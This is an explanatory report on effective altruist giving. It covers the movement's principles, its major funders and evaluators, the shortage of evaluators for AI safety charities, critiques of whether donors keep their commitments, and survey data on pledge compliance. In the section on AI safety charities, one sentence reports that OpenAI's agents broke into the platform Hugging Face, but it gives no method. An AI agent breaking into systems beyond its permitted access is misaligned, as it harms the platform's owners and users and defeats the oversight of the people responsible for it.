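# How Effective Altruist Donors Allocate Money and How Evaluators Rate AI Safety Charities

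## Effective altruism, its donors and the bodies that advise them

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Its members give to charity on that basis, and some also choose their careers that way. Seventeen people settled on the name in December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, which still promotes the movement's ideas. Much of the moral argument is older and comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who has written for decades about what people in rich countries owe to the very poor.

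Most of the movement's money goes to global health, animal welfare and reducing global catastrophic risk, which is the risk of worldwide harm from sources such as AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Cause prioritisation means ranking these problems by how much good extra resources would do in each.

### The principles a donor can be held to

How much a person should give is the least settled of the movement's principles. The philosopher William MacAskill led the drafting of the Centre's definition, which says that effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping other people the most, and then act on what they find. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a stricter version, defining it as working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources and using the findings to improve the world. People can do more good by giving more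 or by making what they give go further, and the phrase "a given unit" limits the definition to the second. MacAskill deliberately left out a duty to give more, because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted no duty of sacrifice in the definition, and because he thought that including one would put off people who do not believe in strong duties to give.

Unlike MacAskill's definition, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* lists a "commitment to others", which means being willing to take significant personal action. It leaves individuals to decide what counts as significant for them, and only a pledge sets a specific amount. A well-paid lawyer who gives one per cent of her salary to an excellent charity therefore fits MacAskill's definition but may not meet the Centre's principle. She breaks the 10% Pledge only if she has signed it. Members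 disagree about whether effective altruism is a duty at all. Of the 1,843 who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5 per cent described it as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. Anyone could answer that survey, and MacAskill treats its figures as only suggestive.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* ask donors to be impartial, giving no extra weight to those who resemble them or who live near them in space or time. This applies only to the resources a person has chosen to devote to altruism, so it allows spending on one's own children. The Centre adds, with less confidence, that impartiality often leads to a focus on people in developing countries, animals and future generations. Two impartial donors can still fund entirely different causes because they disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters or how likely an AI catastrophe is. But the principle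 does rule out treating a cause as the most important one because of a personal tie to it.

Having chosen a cause, the donor should look for the charity with the highest cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar spent. Effective altruists usually mean the good done by the next dollar, because most programmes have diminishing returns: a charity with a superb average record may have nothing useful left to do with another million. How much extra money a charity could use well is its room for more funding. They also reason in terms of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the Centre's own example, a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving five lives for certain, since

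0.10 × 100 = 10 lives in expectation, against 5.

The case for giving to AI safety depends heavily on this calculation, because any one grant will probably not prevent a catastrophe. The Centre concedes that the principle is hard to apply when nobody supplies the probabilities.

The last principle is to count only the difference that one's gift makes, which effective altruists call its counterfactual impact. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give the example of a researcher named Alice. If Alice wins a grant to study a question that ten other teams are also studying, the grant's impact is much smaller than it appears from her published results, since another team would probably have found them anyway. The money might also have funded Bob's work if Alice had not won the grant.

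The idea is simple, but its application is often bitterly disputed. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, once granted $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Campos and Schiff report that critics believe the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Both sides accept the same principle but disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which no one can observe.

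A donor's generosity is much easier to check than their counterfactual impact. Donors can report their income and gifts in a survey, but judging counterfactual impact requires a theory of what everyone else would have done.

### Who gives

The most visible ordinary donors are those who have taken the 10% Pledge, a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of income to highly effective charities. Giving What We Can started the pledge in 2009. Its *The 10% Pledge* reports 11,153 pledgers from 118 countries, up from the roughly 3,500 that MacAskill reported in 2019. Another 1,603 people have taken a trial pledge, choosing the share of income and the period themselves, and 22 have promised to give away everything above a fixed living allowance. Pledgers choose their own charities, and any charity qualifies if the donor honestly believes it is among the most effective.

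Many people give along these lines without taking a pledge. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, had more than 35,000 donors in a single year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Some of them have surely pledged as well.

A smaller group is earning to give, choosing jobs partly for their pay in order to donate more. MacAskill mentions people who went into finance for this reason. The best-known example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who became one of the movement's leading advocates and financial backers, and who is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. His fraud badly damaged the movement's reputation, though *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) finds its ideas recovering in the technology world. The amount donated matters more for people earning to give than for other donors, because someone who took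 a trading job in order to donate, and then donates little, has lost the reason for taking it.

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had brought their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the donations that its roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record at a little over $80 million a year, so the two funders' commitments to GiveWell's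 recommendations alone are almost nineteen times as large.

The large funders of AI safety are a slightly different set. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies.

Employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, may soon matter much more as donors. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November 2026. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify their timing or recipients, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly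 $80 billion* (2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Who advises them

Few donors do their own research. In a memo for a summit of the field in May 2026, Moore (2026), who works on partnerships at Giving What We Can, counts more than 70 organisations that direct money towards effective charities. They do three different jobs, and many do more than one:

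- A charity evaluator researches charities or programmes and publishes recommendations, so any donor can read the reasons and disagree with them.
- A grantmaker decides where a pool of money goes, often without publishing its full reasoning. Its donors are trusting its judgement.
- A fundraiser finds donors and money for charities that somebody else has usually picked.

GiveWell, founded in 2007, looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. It raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million to programmes such as mosquito nets and vaccination. It became known as an evaluator with a short list of top charities, but it is now also a large grantmaker. About 95 per cent of the money it raised in 2025 was not restricted to one charity, and 71 per cent of what it directed went to programmes outside that list. To qualify, a programme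 must meet a cost-effectiveness threshold. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that it lowered the threshold this year from eight times its benchmark to six because it expects to have more money to fund more programmes. Because of these diminishing returns, donors can expect a dollar given today to do somewhat less good than one given earlier. GiveWell does not recommend AI safety charities.

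Giving What We Can is mainly a fundraiser. It runs the 10% Pledge and tracks members' donations. It applies the counterfactual principle strictly to its own work. It expects the average new pledger to give roughly $100,000 over a lifetime, but credits itself with only about $15,000 of that in effective giving.

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, and does its own research on where the money should go. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* reports over 2,050 members, with more than $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated. Members do not always follow its advice. In 2025 they gave $359 million to charity, of which $193 million went to charities that Founders Pledge recommends.

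EA Funds, now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, collects donations into funds for particular causes and pays them out as grants. Longview Philanthropy serves richer donors. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes tailored advice for people who give over $1 million a year, and funds that include one for frontier AI and one for nuclear weapons policy. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, open to any donor since August 2022, has granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 people, but Longview is closing it and will take no donations after 30 September 2026.

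Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in effective altruism. It began inside GiveWell as the Open Philanthropy Project, became a separate organisation in 2017 and took its present name in late 2025. Since 2014 it has directed over $8 billion through more than 6,000 grants. It chooses causes by their importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little attention it gets) and tractability (how likely extra money is to help). According to Moore, it is also the largest single funder of charities that support other charities, including fundraisers. Several of the bodies a donor consults may therefore have the same funder.

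### AI safety charities and the shortage of evaluators

An AI safety charity is a nonprofit whose main aim is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Some do research, while others train researchers or campaign in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of such a system, mostly through theoretical research. Redwood Research does technical work closer to today's systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) traces Redwood's funding to a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. MATS trains newcomers by pairing them with experienced researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist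 Max Tegmark co-founded, campaigns in public, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

It is hard to tell what any of them has achieved. A malaria charity can count nets and estimate deaths averted, but human extinction, as Campos and Schiff observe, would be a unique and irreversible event. Funders therefore have no past cases to learn from and must rely on indirect signs of progress. The signs they trust depend on the theory of AI risk they already hold.

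Expert advice would be very valuable here, but very little of it is public. Moore finds only nine evaluators in the field with at least three full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking: Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, Founders Pledge, the Centre for Effective Altruism (through EA Funds), Animal Charity Evaluators, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund, Giving Green and the Happier Lives Institute. The count uses "evaluator" loosely, since several of the nine are mainly grantmakers. Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that Moore lists for AI risk, and also the only one for pandemics. Reducing global catastrophic risk now receives the second-largest share of the money the field moves, so a lack of funding is not the obstacle.

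The memo draws on a survey of the organisations and on a spreadsheet that is not public, so outsiders cannot check everything in it. The names are easier to verify than the sums of money. The memo's three-staff cut-off also excludes individuals and very small teams, some of whom publish opinions on AI safety charities. Even so, someone with $500 to donate to reduce AI risk has few options. They can follow Founders Pledge's recommendations, give to a grantmaker that still accepts small gifts, or choose a charity using whatever informal advice they can find.

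## Three views of whether donors follow their stated principles

Observers hold three main views on whether effective altruist donors follow their stated principles. Defenders think they broadly do. Many members think donors, often including themselves, fall short of their own standards. Some academics and journalists think the movement recruits with one cause while its leaders care most about another.

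### Donors broadly do as they say

On this view, effective altruists give more than most people, choose charities that somebody has evaluated, and redirect their money when the evidence changes. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, estimates that Giving What We Can's members have pledged over $3 billion. The pledges cover whole working lives, so members have yet to give much of that money.

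In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) argues that the movement's core ideas are excellent and widely neglected, and that reasonable people can share its goals but disagree about how to achieve them. Chappell, a philosopher, defends the ideas and does not examine how donors give. But if he is right, a donor who picks an unpopular charity for honest reasons has not broken any principle.

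Deworming pills, an early favourite of the movement, show how evidence can change a recommendation. Giving What We Can estimated their cost-effectiveness in 2009 and revised the estimate in 2012, after significant errors were found in the figures behind it. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, add that GiveWell for a time listed one of the main deworming charities as a top charity that could not use new donations well. By 2022 the charity was no longer on the top list. An evaluator that only wanted to keep donors happy would have had little reason to publish any of this. But the episode shows only that evaluators changed their minds, and doesn't reveal how many donors followed them.

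Donors seldom publish their reasoning, but Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, did so in a 2010 guest post for GiveWell. Shultz (2026) recounts in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Amodei was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked against adult tuberculosis or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Shultz, a hostile critic, finds such arithmetic alienating. But a donor who states a moral weight, acts on it and is willing to revise it is doing what the movement asks, so the objection is to the principles themselves rather than to a failure to follow them.

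### Donors fall short of their own standard

Much of the criticism that effective altruist donors don't follow their principles comes from members of the movement. They point out that most effective altruists give less than a tenth of their income, and that some have mostly stopped giving. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, collected many such admissions. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) reports that community leaders widely acknowledge the decline in giving. Many members now regard their jobs as their contribution. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that the movement once used frugality as a "hard-to-fake signal of altruism" and that the signal no longer worked.

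Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the person had pledged. Someone who leaves a bank for a poorly paid research job may do far more good through that work than her donations did. This defence is weaker for more comfortable jobs. Gleiberman lists grants that paid for members' personal assistants, therapy and cleaning. One commenter on the movement's main forum asked why a fund for the long-term future was spending the public's donations on members' health care.

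The largest example she gives is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism bought it in 2022 for just under £15 million as a venue for retreats and conferences, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted $22.8 million for the purchase and renovations. The work of the people who meet at such a venue could in principle justify its cost, but that judgment depends almost entirely on what one thinks the meetings are worth. Stock (2026) writes more generally, in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, that people who judge actions by their overall consequences can often persuade themselves that what suits them is also best for everyone.

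Members also criticise how little checking goes on. One told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement is committed to evidence but that people have "gotten tired of that level of rigour". Others wondered how far a clever outsider can get by reading about a field without training in it. Young (2022) suggests in *EA and Global Poverty* that work on poverty may have become fixed on GiveWell and its top charities. Following GiveWell may still be sensible for a donor with a few hundred dollars and a full-time job, but Young worries that the movement as a whole could miss better opportunities if everyone follows the same list.

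The movement's dependence on a few very rich people also tempts its members to reason less carefully. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a warning that the pseudonymous Sven Rone gave in September 2022, shortly before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed. Rone thought that relying on such donors conflicted with the movement's promise of rational and critical thought, and that members did not seem to notice the conflict.

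Campos and Schiff have a similar worry about AI. The people trying to prevent harm from AI often belong to the same social circles as the people building it, as if environmental campaigners were close friends with oil executives. Campos and Schiff accept that these ties bring influence. For example, the leaders of nearly all the top AI companies signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped it make headlines. But the same ties may discourage funders from supporting anything too hostile to the industry. If so, donors are letting friendship limit a search that is supposed to be impartial. Campos and Schiff call this a potential conflict of interest and do not identify a grant that it stopped.

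### The public case and the money have come apart

Gleiberman mainly accuses the effective altruism movement of dishonesty. She spent four years reading its public websites and forums without taking part, collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them. She concludes that the movement has carried two messages from the start, telling the public about malaria nets while its leaders and committed members concentrate on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), above all from AI. Their outlook is now called longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a very high priority.

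She uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean that both messages use the same words with different meanings. In the public version, impartiality means that a child in sub-Saharan Africa matters as much as a child next door. Among committed members, it mainly means that people who will live in a million years matter as much as people alive now. Similarly, "evidence" refers to randomised trials of a treatment in the public version, but to estimates of expected value based on personal judgement among committed members. Donors drawn in by the public message give to the very poor, while grants at the centre of the movement often go to its own members, to train them and pay them to work on AI.

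The Centre's 2018 documents describe recruitment as a funnel. Books and talks about effective giving usually attract a large audience, and a small number of those people become committed members. Most organisations recruit in a similar way, which isn't dishonest as long as newcomers know what they are being recruited for.

Gleiberman found several influential members who preferred that newcomers not know about the movement's concern with existential risk, at least at first. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can recommended talking to the public about lives saved and letting the most committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". Jonas Vollmer, who helped run Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that the group put the long-term future first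 but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. Giving What We Can's pledge, which in 2011 committed people to fighting poverty in developing countries, now allows any cause.

These quotations are hard to explain away, but they do not show how common the attitude was, because Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and to debates about outreach. Some members objected on the same forums. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged everyone to simply name the cause they thought best. The interest in AI was also public, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty and come to accept the arguments about existential risk, and 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of problems since 2016.

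Members who moved to longtermism remember the change differently. One took several years to accept it and never felt duped. Another, Jan Kulveit, was happy to find that the leaders cared most about AI, but said the movement's communication resembled "a conspiracy or a church", a comparison he admitted was somewhat exaggerated.

A poverty message was misleading only if the people behind it already cared more about something else, so the dates matter. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary treats longtermism as having grown out of a movement that originally worked on poverty and factory farming. Gleiberman thinks this common account is wrong. She points out that the philosopher Toby Ord was already working at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007.

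Bostrom came out of transhumanism, whose supporters hope to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and other human limits. Gleiberman (2023) argues in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism*, that transhumanists recast their enthusiasm for new technologies as concern for safety, while still calling for those technologies. Crary has since paid more attention to these roots, and complains in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026) that longtermists do not mention that the ideas behind their view circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier.

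Campos and Schiff's history supports parts of both accounts. Groups worried about AI had their own donors and culture before effective altruism had a name, and the movement included futurist concerns from the start. But most of the money came later. Effective altruists became the leading funders of AI safety only from about 2015, and Open Philanthropy's grants in the field had reached $330 million by 2023.

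Gleiberman's account, in which the movement's leaders were all steering donors towards AI from the start, doesn't fit well with the early position of Holden Karnofsky, one of the most important of those leaders. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and went on to run Open Philanthropy. According to Taillandier and colleagues, he explained in 2011 why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although he agreed that AI could be an existential risk. Open Philanthropy changed its position in 2015.

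Shultz, one of the press critics of 2026, accuses Anthropic's founders of playing down their connection to effective altruism. Amodei said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist, though he was very sympathetic to much of the movement. His sister and co-founder Daniela called the term a bit outdated in 2025. She is married to Karnofsky, and their wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism. This is decent evidence that the label has become embarrassing. But the founders could follow the movement's principles without using the label, so it is little evidence of whether their giving does.

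### The reply that the principles require donors to change causes

Defenders accept that priorities have changed but deny that this violates the movement's stated principles. Chappell treats effective altruism as a search for the best ways to help, so its conclusions cannot be fixed in advance.

Suppose two donors each want to do the most good with $1,000. One thinks nobody can predictably influence the far future, so she buys mosquito nets. The other thinks even a tiny cut in the risk of human extinction outweighs any number of nets, so he funds AI research. Both are following the same principle, but the first donor would break it if she came to share the second's beliefs and kept buying nets out of habit.

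Taillandier and colleagues, outsiders who interviewed dozens of people in and around the movement, reach a fairly similar conclusion. They interpret the shift towards AI as the result of a struggle between conflicting moral and economic expectations, and reject the charge of inconsistency. They also found some tension between leaders and everyone else. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that leaders' interest in existential risk may have felt out of touch to the rest of the community.

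Gleiberman answers that a principle this broad can excuse anything. Members praise openness to unusual ideas, she says, but in practice they mean openness to one particular set. Gregory Lewis, a long-time member, suggested in 2016 that more people shift their focus from global poverty to the far future than the reverse, and he later attributed the pattern to better reasoning. Gleiberman would attribute it to the recruitment funnel. A good argument and an effective recruitment strategy would both produce this pattern, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

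The defenders' reply excuses donors who honestly changed their minds, but not anyone who recruited people with malaria nets while privately thinking nets a poor use of money. Guides for local groups now advise organisers to mention AI early, so that newcomers do not feel they were recruited by bait and switch. The grantmaker Oliver Habryka would otherwise drop nearly all work outside longtermism, but he said in 2021 that doing so would break implicit promises to the outside world.

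### Four tests of a donor

The three views are often about different questions, because "following the principles" can refer to how much a donor gives, which cause they support, which charity they choose, or how they reason. A donor can follow the principles in some of these ways but not others.

| Test | Donors do as they say | Donors fall short | Message and money differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much? | More than most people | Usually under a tenth | Less of an issue once members work in the movement |
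| Which cause? | Whichever the best arguments favour | Rarely the main complaint | Poverty in public, AI at the centre |
| Which charity? | One that somebody has evaluated | Often the usual list, with little checking | Often the movement's own organisations |
| What reasoning? | Evidence, revised when it changes | Habit, convenience or deference | Arguments that lead recruits one way |

A donor who gives 4 per cent of her income to a malaria charity because GiveWell recommends it is evidence for both of the first two columns. She may give more than her neighbours, but she gives less than a tenth of her income. Young partly agrees with each view. He points out that respondents to a 2020 survey rated poverty highest and that it received the most money, but he suspects that leading members talk about it less than about AI and worries that poverty work has become too cautious.

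The tests can also give different results for people who believe in longtermism. Max Daniel, who has worked for several effective altruist organisations, guessed in 2019 that most longtermists give to charities chosen for their short-term benefits, partly as a symbol. Such a donor might give a tenth of his income to an excellent charity and still ignore his own ranking of causes. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues had a better reason for giving mostly to a malaria charity. He thought that expected values for the far future were "kind of like magic numbers".

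Reasoning is the hardest test to apply, especially in AI safety, where results are hard to measure. People in the field can at least show that they take doubts seriously. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports AI safety work, closed one of its core programmes because it was unsure whether the work did more good than harm.

### What evidence would count

The best evidence that donors follow their stated principles would be payment records, compared with the giving of people who have similar incomes. Surveys are weaker evidence because generous people may be more willing to answer questions about generosity. Changes in donations after an evaluator stops recommending a charity would also help. If donations soon fall, donors are following the evidence, or at least following people who do; otherwise, loyalty is the more likely explanation.

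To show that donors fall short, a critic needs to compare what they did with what they promised. Lapsed pledges would be strong evidence, much stronger than low giving by people who never pledged. The figures should also separate people who gave up salary to work on a cause from those who simply gave less. For expensive projects such as Wytham Abbey, it matters whether the funder wrote down beforehand what the money should achieve and later checked whether it did.

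One way to test whether the movement misleads people is to compare what an organisation told newcomers in a given year with what its leaders believed and funded that year. This is fairer than looking at growth in AI funding, which the movement's defenders also expect. A large gap lasting several years would support Gleiberman, as would a survey in which many former members said they had joined under a false impression. Evidence against her would include introductory material that gave AI as much weight as the leaders did, or large, lasting grants to poverty charities from funders who would not gain recruits by making them.

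Anthropic's founders have named a figure of 80 per cent for their giving, so their conduct can be tested too. Stock says it is time for people who have talked boldly about philanthropy to act. She also mentions a former employee who was asked in his interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. A pledge made under that kind of pressure is weak evidence of conviction, so payments will be better evidence than promises. The choice of recipients will also matter, because grants to groups that campaign against the AI companies would ease Campos and Schiff's worry about conflicts of interest, while refusing to fund any of them, however strong their case, would make it worse.

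## How much effective altruists give, measured against the ten per cent pledge

Most people who call themselves effective altruists give well under 10% of their income. Those who have taken the 10% Pledge give considerably more, but in a typical year many of them also give less than 10%. These findings come from the EA Survey, which collected donation amounts from individual members until 2020, and from Giving What We Can's records of its pledgers' donations up to 2025. Both sources rely heavily on what donors choose to report.

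### How the EA Survey works

The EA Survey ran about every 15 months from 2014 to 2020, skipping 2016. *EA Survey 2020*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, was the last edition to cover donation amounts. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours and people on social media share links to the survey, and anyone with a link can fill it in, so the sample is not random.

Respondents said roughly how much they had donated in the previous calendar year and, in the later editions, how much they planned to donate in the current one. They could also report their income and name the charities they had supported. Nobody checked the answers against receipts, although the analysts dropped a few implausible ones, including a reported donation in the billions.

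Rethink Priorities cites estimates that about 40 per cent of even very engaged members of the movement complete the survey, and about 20 per cent of Giving What We Can's members do. The results could understate how much members give if well-paid people with little spare time skip the survey, or overstate it if people who give little skip the donation question. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

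The survey has not asked about donation amounts since 2020. Its organisers had little space and thought other questions would affect more decisions. They also considered the subject sensitive, and other organisations already publish totals, though these don't show what a typical member gives. The survey's newest figures for individuals therefore describe 2019, before Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light and before Anthropic existed.

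### What respondents gave in 2019

In 2020, 2,056 people took the survey and 1,423 answered the donation question. About a fifth of those who answered had given nothing. The median donation was $528, and the median share of income donated was 2.96 per cent. Twenty per cent gave at least 10 per cent of their income, and 36 per cent gave at least 5 per cent. Donations cluster at exactly 10 per cent, probably because of the pledge.

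The share of people giving at least a tenth of their income is 20 per cent after Rethink Priorities' adjustments to reported incomes, and 25.6 per cent without them. The adjustments were made because some people reported a donation but no income, or an implausibly small income. Rethink Priorities replaced missing incomes with a typical figure for people in the same country with the same student status, and it counted any income below $5,000 as $5,000. For example, a student who reports an income of $3,000 and a donation of $400 has given 13 per cent of her income, but is counted as giving 8 per cent.

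Another 633 people skipped the donation question. Suppose they all gave less than a tenth. Then about 285 people out of 2,056 reached a tenth:

0.20 × 1,423 ≈ 285, and 285 ÷ 2,056 ≈ 14 per cent.

If all 633 people who skipped the question had given at least a tenth of their income, the share giving that much would be 45 per cent. That is very unlikely, since generous donors have less reason to skip the question.

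| People counted | Share giving a tenth or more |
|---|---|
| Those who answered, without estimated incomes | 25.6% |
| Those who answered, with estimated incomes | 20% |
| All respondents, if everyone who skipped the question gave less than a tenth | About 14% |

By every one of these figures, a large majority gave less than a tenth of their income. Students made up 45 per cent of the 2018 sample, but that explains little of the low giving. Among respondents in full-time work who were not students and earned more than $10,000, the median share was 2.92 per cent, almost the same as for all respondents, and 23.9 per cent gave a tenth or more.

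Donations rise with income, age and years in the movement. After allowing for age and income, someone who has been involved for 10 per cent longer gives about 6 per cent more. People may become more generous as they stay, or the less generous may leave and stop answering surveys.

The survey also provides some evidence about members who regard their jobs as their contribution. People working for effective altruist nonprofits made up 8 per cent of those who stated a career, and they gave 12 per cent of the money. They earned about as much as people at other nonprofits and seem to have given somewhat more, though the margins of error overlap. They had not simply replaced donating with direct work, although they might have given far more in better-paid jobs.

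The mean was $7,516, about fourteen times the median, because a few donors gave very large amounts. 1.3 per cent of donors gave 60 per cent of the $10.7 million that respondents reported. The code in Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, a longer version of the analysis, uses the top 1.3 per cent of all respondents, about 26 people. A donor needed to give almost $10,000 to be in the top 10 per cent, and almost $90,000 to be in the top 1 per cent.

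Rethink Priorities also made a rough estimate of what all effective altruists other than billionaires give. For each person who answered the donation question, 0.445 people skipped it, and the analysts assumed that these people gave half as much. They then assumed that 30 per cent of the movement had taken the survey:

$10.7 million × (1 + 0.445 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.30 ≈ $43.6 million a year.

A colleague who allowed for more uncertainty in each step estimated a range of $41 million to $140 million, with a midpoint of $78 million. Giving What We Can alone was reporting roughly $70 million a year at the time. Some of that came from very rich donors, but $43.6 million still seems too low.

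### People who pledged and people earning to give

Rethink Priorities found that fewer than half of respondents who said they had ever taken the pledge gave a tenth of their income in 2019, excluding those who earned under $5,000 or did not report their donations. In the previous year's survey, the median pledger gave 8.87 per cent.

These figures may be unfair to pledgers. Someone who took the pledge in early 2020 would have reported donations for 2019, before the promise applied. The question also asked whether people had ever pledged, so it included some who may since have resigned. Pledgers' plans for the current year are less affected by the timing problem, but only about half planned to give a tenth, so timing doesn't seem to explain most of the shortfall. An earlier analysis of the survey found that around 40 per cent of self-described members reported donations too low to be consistent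 with the pledge, and suggested that the most likely cause was people drifting away over time.

Pledgers donate nearly twice as much as other members of similar age, income and background. But generous people are more likely to pledge, so the pledge may account for only part of the difference.

In the 2020 survey, the median donation among people earning to give was $2,000, or 4.58 per cent of income. Only about 30 per cent of them gave a tenth. While 38 per cent gave less than $1,000, 21 per cent gave $20,000 or more. Because of these larger donations, people earning to give supplied nearly half of all the money reported, although they made up only about 15 per cent of respondents who stated a career.

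People earning to give who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014 gave far more, with a median of around 20 per cent of income and about $20,000. Many of the others were new to the movement and may have been starting careers that would later pay well. Some may have been saving to donate later. The survey did not define "earning to give", so respondents could choose it if they had an ordinary job and gave some money away. But early members who stopped donating had probably also stopped describing themselves as earning to give, or left the movement altogether, so the high figures for early members are a poor guide to what today's newcomers will give in ten years.

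### Why members give less than they want to

In the 2018 survey, 24 per cent of respondents said they were donating as much as they wanted. Another 57 per cent said they gave less than they wanted because of financial constraints, and 17 per cent gave less for other reasons. In their written explanations, some mentioned a spouse or partner, and others doubted that they could find an effective charity.

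About three-quarters of respondents therefore thought they gave less than they wanted to, which supports the members who say the movement doesn't live up to its standards. The most common reason, "financial constraints", is hard to assess because it could describe a student with no income, a worker with large debts or someone who would rather not move to a smaller flat. Full-time workers who weren't students gave a median of 3.7 per cent in that survey, so for many of them the constraint was probably partly a choice about how to live.

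### Planned and actual donations

Survey results conflict on whether effective altruists give as much as they plan to. Rethink Priorities used anonymised email addresses to match the 2019 and 2020 survey responses of 441 people. Their planned and actual donations were very strongly correlated (0.948). They generally gave slightly more than they had planned, by a median of $68 and a mean of $1,139, though not every statistical test found the difference significant.

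The full samples look much worse. Respondents in 2019 planned to give a median of $1,075 that year, but respondents in 2020 reported giving a median of $528 in 2019. For 2018 and 2019 combined, the median donation was about $450 below the median plan. Pledgers as a group also fell short.

Both results can be true if people who keep to their plans are more likely to return to the survey and leave an email address. Suppose ten people each plan to give $1,000. Four of them give $1,100 and answer the next year's survey with the same email address. The other six give $400 and answer without one. The four matched donors each exceeded their plans by $100, but the median donation among all ten is $400, $600 less than planned.

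The gap in the full samples could also come from a change in who answers. If more people with low incomes answer the second survey, actual donations will look lower than planned ones even if everybody kept to their plans. New members can't be the whole explanation, because Rethink Priorities found a similar shortfall among people who had joined before 2019. The matched group's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the 2019 survey came out in August, when people had already made some of the year's donations and had a good idea of what they could afford.

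### What Giving What We Can's records show

Giving What We Can's records are newer than the survey and cover many more pledgers. They include donations made through its own platform, which it can verify, and donations that pledgers say they made elsewhere. The organisation encourages pledgers to record their giving but does not require it.

Its evaluation for 2020–2022 found that the average pledger's recorded donations stayed level or rose over time, because people who kept giving gave more and so made up for those who stopped. More data reversed that conclusion. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that about 59 per cent of pledgers record a donation in their first year, but only about 30 per cent do so five years later. The evaluation describes the decline with a simple formula, in which *t* is the number of years since the pledge:

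share recording a donation = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^*t*

The share starts at 59.4 per cent and falls towards a floor of 27.8 per cent, closing 48 per cent of the remaining gap each year. It is therefore 44 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and 29 per cent after five.

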